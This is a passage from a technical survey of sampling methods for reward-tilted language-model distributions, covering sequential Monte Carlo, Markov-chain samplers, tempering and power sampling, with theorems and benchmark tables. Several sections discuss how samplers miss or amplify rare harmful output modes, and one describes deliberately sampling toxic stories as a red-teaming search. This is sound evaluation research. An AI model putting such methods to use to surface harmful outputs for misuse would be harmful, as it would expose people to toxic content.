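The last experiment used a simple formula instead of a trained value function. The task was to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", which the base model managed in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The formula set V̂ to zero if a partial text contained an "e", and otherwise to a constant α raised to the number of tokens left. With this V̂, controlled decoding blocks every token containing an "e", and it produced a sentence about buying "two hamburgars". VGB can instead delete earlier words that leave no good way to continue without an "e". Another language model, used as a judge, rated VGB's sentences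 as more coherent than those from controlled decoding over a wide range of α.

### Continuations the value model has never seen

VGB's main guarantee requires V̂ to be roughly right for every partial text, including those that lead to rare modes. Developers usually train V̂ on completions drawn from the base model, and these completions seldom contain a rare mode.

In the three-mode example with β = 1, suppose the reward correctly scores the harmful mode C at −10. The training data contained no C texts, so V̂ gives partial C texts a value of 1, the same as the harmless A texts they resemble. Controlled decoding then returns C about 6 times in 100,000, roughly 22,000 times as often as q does. Using the true reward for the last token doesn't help, because once a text belongs to C, every possible last token has the same weight of exp(−10), and the rescaling cancels it.

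VGB handles this case well if it has the true reward. At the last token, finishing has weight exp(−10) and deleting has weight 1, so the walk backtracks more than 99.99% of the time. A developer could get a similar effect by checking complete texts and rejecting the bad ones. Both methods need a reliable score for complete texts.

Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores C at 10 and V̂ still gives partial C texts a value of 1. VGB then enters the C branch about as rarely as the base model produces C, so a walk of ordinary length will probably miss it and, like best-of-N at small N, fail to reveal the error in the reward. If the developer later trains V̂ on more data that includes a few C texts, the harmful mode could suddenly become common.

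Checking V̂ on base draws does not rule this out. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where texts have H bits and one text holds about half the tilted mass, but V̂ does not reflect what distinguishes that text from the others. For H = 100, the average relative error of V̂ over base draws is only about 10⁻¹⁵, yet an algorithm that relies on V̂ would have to guess 50 bits to find the text. A small mean squared error in V̂ itself does not rule out the problem either, because the true values along the path to a rare mode can be tiny for most of the text.

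An algorithm that keeps only the best partial texts can discard a rare mode even when the values are exact. Beam search, a common method, extends a fixed number of partial texts and keeps those with the highest values. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, one branch contains mostly worthless texts and a few with the maximum reward, while every text in the other branch has a tiny reward. The second branch's average value is twice the first's, so beam search discards the first branch, even though that branch holds at least a third of the tilted mass. For texts of 40 tokens, this happens even with a beam of 500,000 partial texts.

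VGB does have a guarantee when V̂ is accurate only on average, provided that the average is over q. After a number of steps that grows as H⁵, and apart from a fraction δ of q's mass, no text is more than

48H(1 + ε)²/δ

times less likely than under q. For H = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that factor is about 580,000. The guarantee says nothing about modes with a tilted mass below δ, and it sets no limit on how much more likely a harmful text can become. Testing whether V̂ meets the condition is also difficult, because it requires samples from q.

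## Sequential Monte Carlo on partial texts

VGB compensates for an imperfect value function by deleting tokens and trying again, one step at a time. Sequential Monte Carlo instead extends many partial texts, or particles, in parallel, and regularly replaces the poor ones with copies of the promising ones. Engineers used it long before language models, for example to track a robot's position.

### Extend, weight, resample

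The simplest version with N particles works as follows:

1. Start with N copies of the empty text.
2. Extend each particle by one token drawn from the base model.
3. Give each particle the weight V̂(longer text)/V̂(shorter text).
4. Draw N particles from the current ones with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. This resampling copies some particles and discards others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the texts are complete. In the last round, use exp(r/β) in place of V̂(longer text), and return one particle drawn according to its weight.

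If step 2 uses a proposal other than the base model, the weight also includes the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the new token.

In the last section's example, the base model tosses 100 fair coins and only the all-tails text is allowed. With exact values, particles that toss heads get weight 0, and copies of the others replace them. A run with 20 particles takes 2,000 tosses and fails only if all 20 particles toss heads in the same round, which happens in about one run in 10,000.

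Without resampling, each particle's weights would multiply over the rounds until one particle usually held nearly all the weight. Statisticians call this degeneracy and measure it with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after rescaling the weights to sum to 1. It is N if all weights are equal and 1 if one particle has all the weight. Four particles with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes the common rule of resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold.

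A high effective sample size doesn't show that the particles cover the target. In the three-mode example, 100 base draws with 90 A texts and 10 B texts have an effective sample size of 42. If a C text replaces one of the A texts, the effective sample size falls to about 1, even though the sample now includes the mode with most of the tilted mass.

### How a mode disappears

Step 4 uses multinomial resampling. A particle of average weight has a 1/N chance of being picked in each of the N draws, so it disappears with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 0.37. If it was the only particle in its mode, the run loses that mode permanently, because later rounds only extend the survivors. Even if all weights stay equal, a given particle has an 84% chance of having no descendants after ten rounds.

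Resampling drops some particles and replaces them with copies of others. When the weights are equal, this leaves each mode's share unchanged on average. Over a long text, though, a mode that starts with one of 32 particles ends up with all 32 in about one run in 32, and with none in the other runs. Taking one text from each of many runs may therefore give the right proportions, even though 32 texts from a single run may all come from one mode.

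Resampling can also preserve a harmful mode. Suppose again that the reward correctly scores mode C at −10, but V̂ gives partial C texts a value of 1, like the A texts they resemble. If each text's mode is settled early and the program then resamples after every token, all 32 particles almost certainly share one early ancestor after 200 rounds. If that ancestor belongs to C, the final reward can't remove C, because every particle has the same low score. So the method returns C about as often as controlled decoding does. A program that resamples only when the effective sample size is low would mostly avoid this, since equal weights don't trigger resampling.

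Systematic resampling reduces the random losses. It lays the weights end to end on a line and picks the particles found at N evenly spaced points, starting from a random offset. A particle of average weight always survives, but one with half the average weight still disappears half the time. After resampling, *Sampling for Quality* proposes changes to the particles and accepts or rejects them by a rule that preserves the target. This can restore some of the lost variety.

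### Learned look-ahead

Earlier work on language models weighted the particles using information from at most a few tokens ahead. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to estimate how a partial text would eventually score. They call these networks twist functions, a term from the statistical literature. The ideal twist function is the value function V. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that developers either learn twist functions or design them by hand, for example by favouring partial sentences with words typical of the desired grammar.

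Zhao and colleagues train V̂ by comparing two distributions over partial texts of each length. The first is the distribution of truncated samples from q, and the second is the base model reweighted by V̂. Training raises V̂ on samples from the first and lowers it on samples from the second. This minimises the KL divergence in the direction that is large when the second distribution misses part of the first, which should make the sampler less likely to discard a good text early.

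But training needs samples from q. If rejection sampling is too slow, the method instead trains on its own current outputs, weighted by the true reward, so a mode the sampler never reaches contributes nothing to training.

The learned V̂ can also guide the proposal, with each particle's next token sampled by controlled decoding. A particle's weight is then the average of V̂ over the base model's next token, divided by V̂ at the particle's current text. If V̂ is consistent in the sense of the last section, every weight is 1 until the final reward, so resampling is unnecessary before then.

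### Auditing a sampler through log Z

Sequential Monte Carlo also estimates the normalising constant Z. The estimate, Ẑ, is the product of the average weights from each round, with V̂ of the empty text set to 1. Its expected value is exactly Z, regardless of the number of particles or the quality of V̂. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected value of log Ẑ is at most log Z. Zhao and colleagues show that the shortfall is at least KL(s, q), where s is the distribution of the sampler's output.

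They also derive an upper bound, which needs an exact sample from q. The program places this sample among the particles and keeps at least one copy of it through each resampling. The average of log Ẑ is then at least log Z, and the excess is at least KL(q, s). If the two bounds are close, both KL divergences must be small.

The three-mode example shows why the upper bound matters. Importance sampling is the special case without resampling, and log Z is 1.35. With 100 base draws, 99% of runs contain no C text and give a log Ẑ near 0.5. The lower bound is 0.54, and most runs give no sign that it is too low. An exact sample from q belongs to C 57% of the time, and log Ẑ then rises to 5.4. The upper bound is therefore about 3.3, and the wide gap between the bounds shows that the estimate is unreliable.

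Getting the exact sample can be as hard as the original problem. For some conditions, it is easier to generate the text first and then take the condition from it. If the base model writes 25 tokens and the last 10 become the required ending, the first 15 are an exact sample given that ending. This works for randomly generated endings but not for one the developer chose in advance.

Golowich and colleagues add that the gap is only an upper bound on the KL divergences, so a wide gap doesn't prove that the sampler is bad. The audit can also miss small modes, since a mode with a tilted mass of 0.001 appears in about one in a thousand exact samples.

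### Sampling toxic stories on purpose

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on finding rare undesirable outputs. The base model was TinyStories, a small model that writes children's stories. The target was its distribution restricted to stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one such story.

Importance sampling from the base model generally found none. Sequential Monte Carlo with the base model as proposal and learned twists brought the two bounds close together, but only with many particles. When the twists also guided the proposal, the bounds met with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling then made no visible difference, because the proposal already used the information in the twists.

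A second test weighted each story by its probability of being toxic. The table compares single draws from the twist-guided proposal with draws from two fine-tuned models. PPO, the reinforcement learning method developers often use for human feedback, trains one model by minimising KL(s, q). Distributional policy gradient trains the other by minimising KL(q, s). The last two columns are for a different task, writing 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token continuation.

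| Method | Toxic stories, KL(s, q) | Toxic stories, KL(q, s) | Infilling, KL(s, q) | Infilling, KL(q, s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 23.9 | 8.9 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 | 1.12 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 19.4 | 14.1 |

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest divergence in one direction and the highest in the other, which suggests that it gives too little probability to part of the target distribution. All three methods did much worse on infilling, which conditions on a text's ending.

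*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a proposal to find low-reward outputs, then trains the language model to produce them less often. In a proof of concept, this gave a better trade-off between average performance and the probability of undesired outputs than other reinforcement learning methods.

### Two conditions and two million particles

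In March 2026, Golowich and colleagues gave two conditions under which the basic algorithm works. The first is that the token-level coverage C is small, so that q never makes a next token much more likely than the base model does. The second is that V̂ is accurate on average over q. For each length, let 1 + χ² be the average of V̂/V multiplied by the average of V/V̂, with both averages over q. If χ² is bounded at every length, then for texts of H tokens the total variation distance from q is at most

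√( H² · C · (1 + χ²) / N ).

If V̂ is exact, or wrong by the same factor everywhere, χ² is zero, and if the errors are moderate, χ² is small. In the last section's example, V̂ was 10% too high after every *a*, which badly distorted controlled decoding over long texts. But 1 + χ² is only 1.002 in that example, so the error hardly changes the number of particles in the bound.

The length H matters much more. For H = 100, C = 2, exact values and an error of 0.1, the bound gives N = 100² · 2/0.1², or two million particles. The sampler would then generate 200 million tokens to return one 100-token text.

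Practitioners use far fewer particles. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports that quality levels off at about 10 to 25 particles and uses 10. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that fill in masked tokens, reports that benchmark scores rise steadily as the number of particles increases from one to four.

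Two million particles is an upper bound, and some problems need far fewer. Suppose the base model generates 100 independent tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each 1 doubles the text's weight. Under q, each token is then 1 with probability 2/3. The token-level coverage is below 2, and by a formula in the paper's appendix, about 13 particles are enough for an error of 0.1.

Zhu and Lu also obtain a guarantee with fewer particles, using a different assumption: no token raises or lowers V̂ by more than a factor L. With exact values, L = 2 and the same length and error, their bound gives 32,000 particles. The assumption excludes dead ends, where one wrong token makes the value zero. The bound also grows quickly if V̂ is inconsistent, reaching about 12 million particles with a 1% inconsistency at each step.

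The plateau at 10 to 25 particles is weak evidence that these samplers are close to their targets. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* measures quality by the average of log Ẑ, which is the lower bound on log Z. In the three-mode example, this average also seems to level off, rising only from 0.44 at 10 draws to 0.48 at 25, even though log Z is 1.35.

### Why one particle can be better than many

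Golowich and colleagues also prove that the basic algorithm sometimes needs at least on the order of √H particles, even with exact values. Their proof uses the coin example above. Each particle counts in proportion to its share of the total weight, so in rounds where many particles toss a 1, each 1 counts for less. With ten particles, each output token is 1 about 65.1% of the time instead of 66.7%. This bias occurs at every token, and over 10,000 tokens it adds up to a distance of about 0.9 between the output distribution and q.

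Controlled decoding with exact values has no such bias and uses only one particle. The paper's SMC-RS algorithm combines the two methods. It picks a particle at random, extends it by a token, and accepts the result with probability proportional to V̂(longer text)/V̂(shorter text), repeating until it has N accepted particles. It accepts or rejects each extension independently of the others. The error is at most the sum of √χ² over all lengths, divided by √N, so with exact values a single particle is enough. In the example with 10% error and H = 100, about 2,200 particles guarantee an error of at most 0.1, compared with 1.5 million for the basic algorithm.

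No fixed number of particles is enough for all lengths if V̂ can be wrong by a constant factor. Golowich and colleagues prove this for every method that chooses which partial texts to keep without looking at the values of longer ones. In their construction, the value of a token becomes visible only later. If all particles make the same choice at that token, the choice is wrong half the time. If they split between the two choices, each group has at most N − 1 of the N particles and faces a smaller version of the same problem before the value becomes visible.

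By the theorem, any such method needs more than log H/(4 log log H) particles when the text length H, in tokens, is large enough. Otherwise, in some cases, it almost entirely misses a set of texts with at least half the tilted mass. This bound is only about 1.3 for a million tokens, while the known guarantees need a number of particles at least proportional to H. Looking ahead before discarding a text might narrow this gap, but nobody has shown how much it would help.

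### Better sampling and better answers

To test their conditions, Golowich and colleagues needed a target they could sample exactly, so they used the same language model as both the base model and the target, with a different prompt for each. The ratio of the model's probabilities for a partial text under the two prompts gives the exact value of that text.

In one experiment, the two prompts were identical requests for a short story, so only a misleading V̂ could cause sampling errors. V̂ initially favoured another style, such as a news article. Across 50 such styles, with 32 particles and 64 tokens, the error in V̂ had a correlation of 0.81 with the sampling error. In another experiment, V̂ was exact, and the sampling error rose with the distance between the base model and the target. The theory therefore predicted which cases would be harder, although even on these simple tasks there were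 too few particles for the output to be close to q.

Sequential Monte Carlo gave better answers than best-of-N on mathematics problems. The researchers used a small Qwen2.5 model, a process reward model trained on mathematics, and 32 particles with systematic resampling. To save time, they resampled after blocks of up to 64 or 128 tokens, and at the end they returned the highest-scoring particle. They ran both methods 100 times on each of the 500 competition problems in Math500. Sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems.

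But a more accurate V̂ did not lead to more correct answers. For ten of the problems, the researchers made the process reward model's scores sharper or flatter, and a larger χ² often went with more correct answers. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also make the sampler miss some modes of correct solutions. Missing those modes doesn't matter when any correct solution will do, so high accuracy on such problems is no evidence that a sampler preserves rare modes.

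### What the guarantees leave open for small modes

A guarantee in total variation distance is useful for a rare mode only if the error is smaller than the mode's mass, which requires many particles here. Ensuring that the probability of a one-in-a-million harm at most doubles would require an error of 10⁻⁶, and the bound that gave two million particles would then give 2 × 10¹⁶.

A second theorem by Golowich and colleagues covers value functions that are badly wrong on a few texts. For each length, its error bound adds the probability under q that V̂ undervalues a partial text of that length by more than some factor M. If V̂ undervalues a mode of tilted mass 0.001 this badly for 50 tokens, this adds 0.05 to the bound, and more particles don't reduce it. The sampler could therefore lose the mode completely without violating the bound.

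A stronger guarantee is possible if V̂ is within a constant factor of V for every partial text. The program finishes a run, accepts its output with probability proportional to Ẑ, and otherwise starts again. This works because a text's share of the particles, multiplied by Ẑ, averages exactly Z · q(x) over many runs. In the earlier example where every particle descended from a harmful C text, Ẑ would be about 22,000 times smaller than usual, so the program would almost always reject the run. The number of particles needed for an error of δ grows roughly as H · log(H/δ), so even very small errors are practical to achieve.

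If the reward is wrong, accurate sampling again makes the results worse. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely, but resampling removes this limit because a promising particle can be copied in every round. Suppose a harmful mode requires 13 particular tokens, each with probability 1/2, so the base model produces it about once in 8,000 samples. The reward model mistakenly scores it at 10 and everything else at 0. Best-of-32 returns the mode in about 0.4% of runs. Sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles and exact values for this faulty reward returns it in more than half.

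## Markov chains that get stuck between modes

Sequential Monte Carlo never revises a token it has written, but a Markov chain can start from a complete text and keep changing it. VGB, the random walk that deletes tokens, is one such chain. The most common kind needs no value function, only the ratio q(x′)/q(x) for pairs of complete texts, where the normalising constant Z cancels.

### Metropolis–Hastings and the cost of a bottleneck

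The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from any text x.
2. Draw a candidate x′ from a proposal g(x′|x), for example by rewriting part of x.
3. Move to x′ with probability min(1, q(x′)g(x|x′) / (q(x)g(x′|x))), and otherwise stay at x.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Under q, this rule makes moves from x to x′ as frequent as moves from x′ to x, so if the current text is a sample from q, the next one is too. As long as the proposals can eventually reach every text, the chain converges to q from any starting text.

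How long this takes depends on how likely the chain is to move between modes at each step. Let S be a set of texts with at most half of q's mass, and let φ be the probability that the chain leaves S in one step when its current text is drawn from q restricted to S. Ge, Lee and Risteski (2017), in *Beyond Log-concavity*, call φ the conductance of S. A chain that starts from such a draw leaves S within t steps with probability at most tφ. To be within total variation distance 1/4 of q, it must be outside S with probability at least 1/4, so the mixing time is at least 1/(4φ).

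In the three-mode example, suppose the proposals are fresh draws from the base model. From A or B, the chain proposes a C text on average once every 10,000 steps and always accepts it. From C, it accepts a proposed A text with probability exp(−10) and a proposed B text with probability exp(−8), so it stays in C for about 13,000 steps. A and B together have 43% of the mass and a conductance of 0.0001, so the mixing time is at least 2,500 steps. A 1,000-step run that starts from a base draw misses C nine times out of ten, and if it finds C, it probably stays there until the end.

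As the first section noted, a chain that rewrites one word at a time can get stuck too.

### Resampling one word at a time

Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied such a chain on real models in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*. A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. At each step, the chain picks a random position, hides its token and draws a new one from the model's prediction. A temperature τ controls how random the draw is.

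No single distribution over texts matches all of a masked model's predictions. If one did, changing two tokens would give the same total log ratio in either order. In five masked models, the two orders differed by 0.64 to 0.80 nats on average. The chain still has a unique long-run distribution, but there is no formula for it.

Sana and colleagues prove that the chain mixes fast when tokens have little influence on each other. For each position, take the largest change in the prediction that each other token could cause, in total variation distance, and add these up. If every such sum is at most c < 1, a text of n tokens comes within distance ε of the long-run distribution after

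n(log n + log(1/ε)) / (1 − c)

steps. For BERT, they estimate that c is about 1.04 at τ = 10 and 0.94 at τ = 11. The theorem therefore applies only at temperatures about ten times higher than those at which BERT writes coherent text.

At low temperature, the chain can take exponentially long to leave a group of texts. Suppose that whenever replacing one token would take the text out of the group, the model scores the current token at least Δ higher than the replacement. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens and temperature τ, the chain then leaves the group with probability at most |V| exp(−Δ/τ) per step. For 30,000 tokens and Δ = 20, that is at most about one step in 16,000 at τ = 1 and one in eight trillion at τ = 0.5.

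Sana and colleagues found one such trap in texts made mostly of exclamation marks. They sampled 200 texts of 100 tokens, exactly 90 of them exclamation marks, and calculated the expected change in the number of exclamation marks after one step. The expected change was positive for every sampled text, at both τ = 0.5 and τ = 1. If this holds for every text at the edge of the trap, the time to escape grows exponentially with text length.

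They also ran pairs of chains on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The two chains in each pair started from different passages and used shared randomness to make their texts agree as often as possible. At temperatures above roughly 1.5 to 2, the texts usually became identical within 10,000 steps, and below that they usually did not. This threshold was higher for longer texts.

A chain whose text no longer resembles its starting text may still be stuck in another group of similar texts. In one BERT run, over 10,000 steps, a sentence about an overnight train in the mountains became one about police in Greenville. Along the way, the chain spent hundreds to thousands of steps at a time in small groups of similar sentences.

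### Tempering

Tempering flattens the target to help the chain cross bottlenecks. It uses a series of distributions proportional to q(x)^b, where the power b, also called the inverse temperature, runs from near 0 to 1. At small b, the texts between modes are more probable, so the chain crosses more easily. Simulated tempering runs one chain that sometimes changes b. Parallel tempering runs one chain at each value of b and sometimes swaps the states of neighbouring chains. Both use acceptance rules that preserve the correct distribution at b = 1.

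Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for Rapid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering on Multimodal Distributions*, prove that four conditions together are enough for fast mixing:

- The chain mixes quickly within each mode at every level.
- At the smallest b, it moves quickly between modes.
- Neighbouring levels overlap substantially.
- No mode has far less mass at a small b than at a larger one.

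If the modes are mirror images of each other, the fourth condition holds automatically. Ge and colleagues prove that simulated tempering also works for mixtures of Gaussians that have the same width in every direction but different masses. The algorithm doesn't require the Gaussians' locations as input. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension and the other size parameters, including the mass of the smallest mode.

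More recent results allow modes of different shapes. Son (2026), in *Rapid Convergence of Tempering Chains to Multimodal Gibbs Measures*, considers smooth two-mode distributions with density proportional to exp(−U/ε), where U is an energy and ε is a low temperature. An ordinary chain with local moves takes time exponential in 1/ε, while tempering takes polynomial time. Han, Iyer and Slepčev (2025), in *Polynomial Complexity Sampling from Multimodal Distributions Using Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove a similar result for particles that pass through a series of falling temperatures. Both results assume that the energy function is fixed and that each mode keeps a substantial share of the mass throughout the temperature range.

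### Why tempering misses narrow modes

That last assumption can fail badly in high dimensions. Take two well-separated Gaussian modes in 20 dimensions, each with half the mass, and let one be half as wide as the other. Raising a Gaussian density of width s in d dimensions to the power b and integrating gives a mass proportional to

s^(d(1−b)).

The narrow mode therefore has (1/2)^(20(1−b)) times the mass of the wide one:

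| Power b | Narrow mass : wide mass | Narrow mode's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 1 : 32 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1 : 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 1 : 32,768 | 0.003% |

The narrow mode has about a millionth of the wide mode's volume, and its peak is about a million times as high. Flattening makes the peaks closer in height but leaves the ratio of the modes' volumes unchanged. At b = 0.5, a chain that moves freely between the modes spends only about one step in a thousand in the narrow one. As b rises again, the chain nearly always ends up in the wide mode. A very long run would still give the right proportions, but a run of ordinary length will probably miss the narrow mode, which holds half of the target's mass. In 100 dimensions, the chain would spend only about one step in 10¹⁵ in the narrow mode at b = 0.5.

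According to Han and colleagues, a companion paper by Woodard, Schmidler and Huber proves that tempering slows down exponentially with dimension when the modes have different variances. Lee and Santana-Gijzen (2026) point out in *Sampling from multimodal distributions with warm starts* that, for some variants of this two-mode problem, every algorithm that can only query the density and its gradient needs exponentially many queries.

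A harmful mode made of a few nearly identical texts is narrow in the same sense. Suppose one text has 1% of the mass and a million equally likely texts share the rest. At b = 0.5, the first text's share falls to 0.01%. Flattening a distribution to look for unusual behaviour can therefore make such a mode harder to find.

Sampling becomes much easier if a point in each mode is known (a warm start). Lee and Santana-Gijzen's algorithm reverses the direction of ordinary tempering by concentrating the target around the known points until the modes become similar narrow peaks, which lets the chain jump directly between them. As the algorithm relaxes the peaks back towards the target, it estimates each mode's mass and reweights the modes so that none vanishes.

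If a Markov chain mixes quickly within each mode, a sampler can provably run in polynomial time, though the time grows as the smallest mode's mass shrinks. The guarantee requires a starting point in every mode. Red-teamers, who search for harmful outputs, could supply starting points for the modes they have found, but not for those they have missed.

### QAlign, a chain towards the reward-tilted target

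Modern language models can rewrite much more than one word per step. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, use this in QAlign, which runs a Metropolis–Hastings chain towards the tilted distribution q. At each step, QAlign picks a random position in the current text, keeps everything before it and lets the base model rewrite the rest. The base model's probabilities cancel, so QAlign accepts the new text x′ with probability

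min(1, exp((r(x′) − r(x))/β) · |x|/|x′|),

where |x| is the length of x in tokens. This requires only rewards and the ability to continue a text, so QAlign also works with closed models that don't reveal their probabilities.

Faria and Smith chose β so that QAlign accepted about half of its proposals on 128 training problems, aiming to keep the chain from getting stuck in a single mode. But β also defines the target, so tuning it this way means choosing a target that the chain can move around in easily. A 50% acceptance rate also doesn't show that the chain moves between modes, because many accepted proposals may change only the last few sentences.

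QAlign chooses its final answer by majority vote over the texts in the chain, or picks the text most similar to the others if the task has no short final answer. Faria and Smith tested it on Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, using 1,024 texts per question. QAlign averaged 67.1% over five benchmarks for mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, compared with 53.5% for best-of-N and 62.3% for a plain majority vote. Direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, averaged 65.6% when combined with a majority vote.

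A vote weighted by exp(r/β), which is importance sampling for the same target, scored 59.2%. QAlign may do better because it can keep a good opening and improve the rest, while importance sampling generates each text from scratch. With more computation, best-of-N eventually got worse, whereas QAlign kept improving. But a majority vote returns the most common answer, so these scores don't test whether the chain gives small modes the right probability.

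### Sampling from the power distribution

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses a similar chain without a reward model. Its target is the power distribution, proportional to p(x)^α with α = 4, which favours texts to which the base model already assigns high probability. This is also a tilted distribution, with the reward r(x) = β(α − 1) log p(x).

Sampling each token at a low temperature of 1/α differs from sampling from the power distribution because it ignores what comes later. Suppose the text "ab" has probability 0.4 and "ba", "bb" and "bc" have 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives *a* and *b* weights of 0.4² and 0.6² as the first token, so it opens with *a* 31% of the time. The power distribution gives them weights of 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², so it opens with *a* 57% of the time, because *a* leads to the most probable complete text.

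Karan and Du build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After sampling each block at low temperature, their program runs ten Metropolis–Hastings steps. Each step picks a random position in the text generated so far and proposes replacing everything after it with a new continuation, also sampled at low temperature. For a typical answer of 679 tokens, the program generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

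On MATH500 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 49.6% to 74.8%. Training the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers, raised it to 78.5%. On HumanEval programming problems, the chain scored 57.3%, while the model trained with GRPO on mathematics alone scored 53.7%. The chain's answers also stayed more varied than those of the GRPO-trained model, and with many attempts at each problem, the chain solved more problems.

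Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0% on MATH500, so it accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained. Accuracy stopped rising after about ten steps per block, but that doesn't show that the chain had mixed. Karan and Du warn that the mixing time can be exponential.

### Cutting at decision points

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) argue in *Reasoning with Sampling* (which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper) that random cuts create a bottleneck. A proof by induction and a proof by contradiction are separate modes, and the first few tokens may determine which one the model writes. If token 10 of a 1,000-token proof settles the method, only about one cut in 100 comes early enough to change it, and the rest change only details of the same proof.

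Their method cuts more often where the model suddenly becomes less certain about the next token. Uncertainty is measured by the entropy of the next-token distribution, and the probability of a cut is proportional to the fourth power of the rise in entropy. A correction in the acceptance rule keeps the target distribution the same. Zhou and colleagues tested this by rewriting texts 16 times from each of several cuts. When they cut at the largest rises, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% when they cut at the smallest.

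They also prove that this can speed up mixing. In their model of reasoning, a text of T tokens contains k decisions, the first at token b₁. A chain that cuts at decisions mixes in about k steps, while one that cuts uniformly needs at least on the order of T/b₁ steps. For T = 1,000, k = 10 and b₁ = 5, that is about 10 steps versus at least 200, ignoring constants. But the theorem assumes that all complete lines of reasoning have roughly equal probability, so it doesn't cover rare modes.

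The new cuts improved on uniform ones for all five models and all four benchmarks. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 79.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 67.4% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Zhou and colleagues also compared their chain with a version of best-of-N that generated at least as many tokens and returned the answer with the highest average log probability. The chain scored higher in all six comparisons when best-of-N used ordinary samples, and in five of six when it used low-temperature samples.

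### Hill climbing at realistic budgets

Higher accuracy could also come from a search that finds probable texts without sampling from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) conclude in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that this is what happens. They compared 400-step Metropolis–Hastings chains with a greedy hill climber, which ignores the correction for the proposal. As α grew, the chains behaved increasingly like the hill climber, accepting a candidate mainly when it was more probable and then staying near the same highly probable texts.

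The acceptance rule helps explain this. If the base model generates the proposals, the ratio in the rule is (p(x′)/p(x))^(α−1), apart from a correction for length. Two versions of a block often differ by tens of nats in log probability. With α = 4, a candidate that is 10 nats less probable has an acceptance probability of about e⁻³⁰, or one in ten trillion. With Karan and Du's low-temperature proposals, the fourth powers cancel. The ratio then depends on how concentrated the model's next-token distributions are, so the chain moves towards texts where they are more concentrated.

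Talwar and colleagues also tested Power-SMC, a 2026 particle method by Azizi and colleagues for the same target. With 64 particles and α = 4, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. After repeated resampling, the final particles had only six distinct openings among them. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 also barely changed the outputs' log probabilities, although it changes the target a great deal.

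If the gains come from search, a simpler search should achieve them too. Talwar and colleagues tried best-of-N with low-temperature samples, choosing the answer with the highest average log probability. A second version writes 16 texts in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
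|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-N | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-16 with copying | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned towards the target | failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Copying the most probable texts recovered 6.9 of the 7.5 points that Power-SMC gained over low-temperature sampling on Qwen2.5-7B, and 3.9 of 4.9 points on Phi-3.5. Plain best-of-N recovered only about half of the gain on these two models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, copying did worse than low-temperature sampling for all three models, but Power-SMC gained almost nothing there.

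These results are consistent with the advantage over best-of-N that Zhou and colleagues found. Their best-of-N did not copy promising openings, and a chain that returns to early decisions can search better even when its distribution is not close to the target.

### Whether faithful sampling helps

Talwar and colleagues trained models to sample directly from the power distribution to test whether the distribution itself is a good target. Their method, Power-RLOO, uses reinforcement learning to minimise KL(s, target), where s is the trained model's distribution. It samples at temperature 1/α from the start, so training only has to teach the model to account for later tokens. They trained for 200 steps at each of α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4.

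With an explicit model, KL(s, target) can be tracked during training, but only up to an unknown constant, so one can measure how much it has fallen but not how far it is from zero. As the first section explained, this direction of the KL divergence also penalises missing modes only weakly. Unlike Power-SMC, the trained model did shift towards more probable texts as α grew.

Training towards the target clearly helped only one of the three models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training gave the highest scores of any method, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, where low-temperature sampling scored 35.1%. For Phi-3.5, training did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 and about as well as best-of-N. Talwar and colleagues conclude that sampling the power distribution more faithfully helps only if the base model is already good at the task. The evidence comes from only three small models and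 two benchmarks, but it counts against the idea that the chains work because they approximate their target well.

Mild sharpening, at α = 1.5, also made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more likely to find at least one correct answer in many attempts. Higher values of α reduced this chance.

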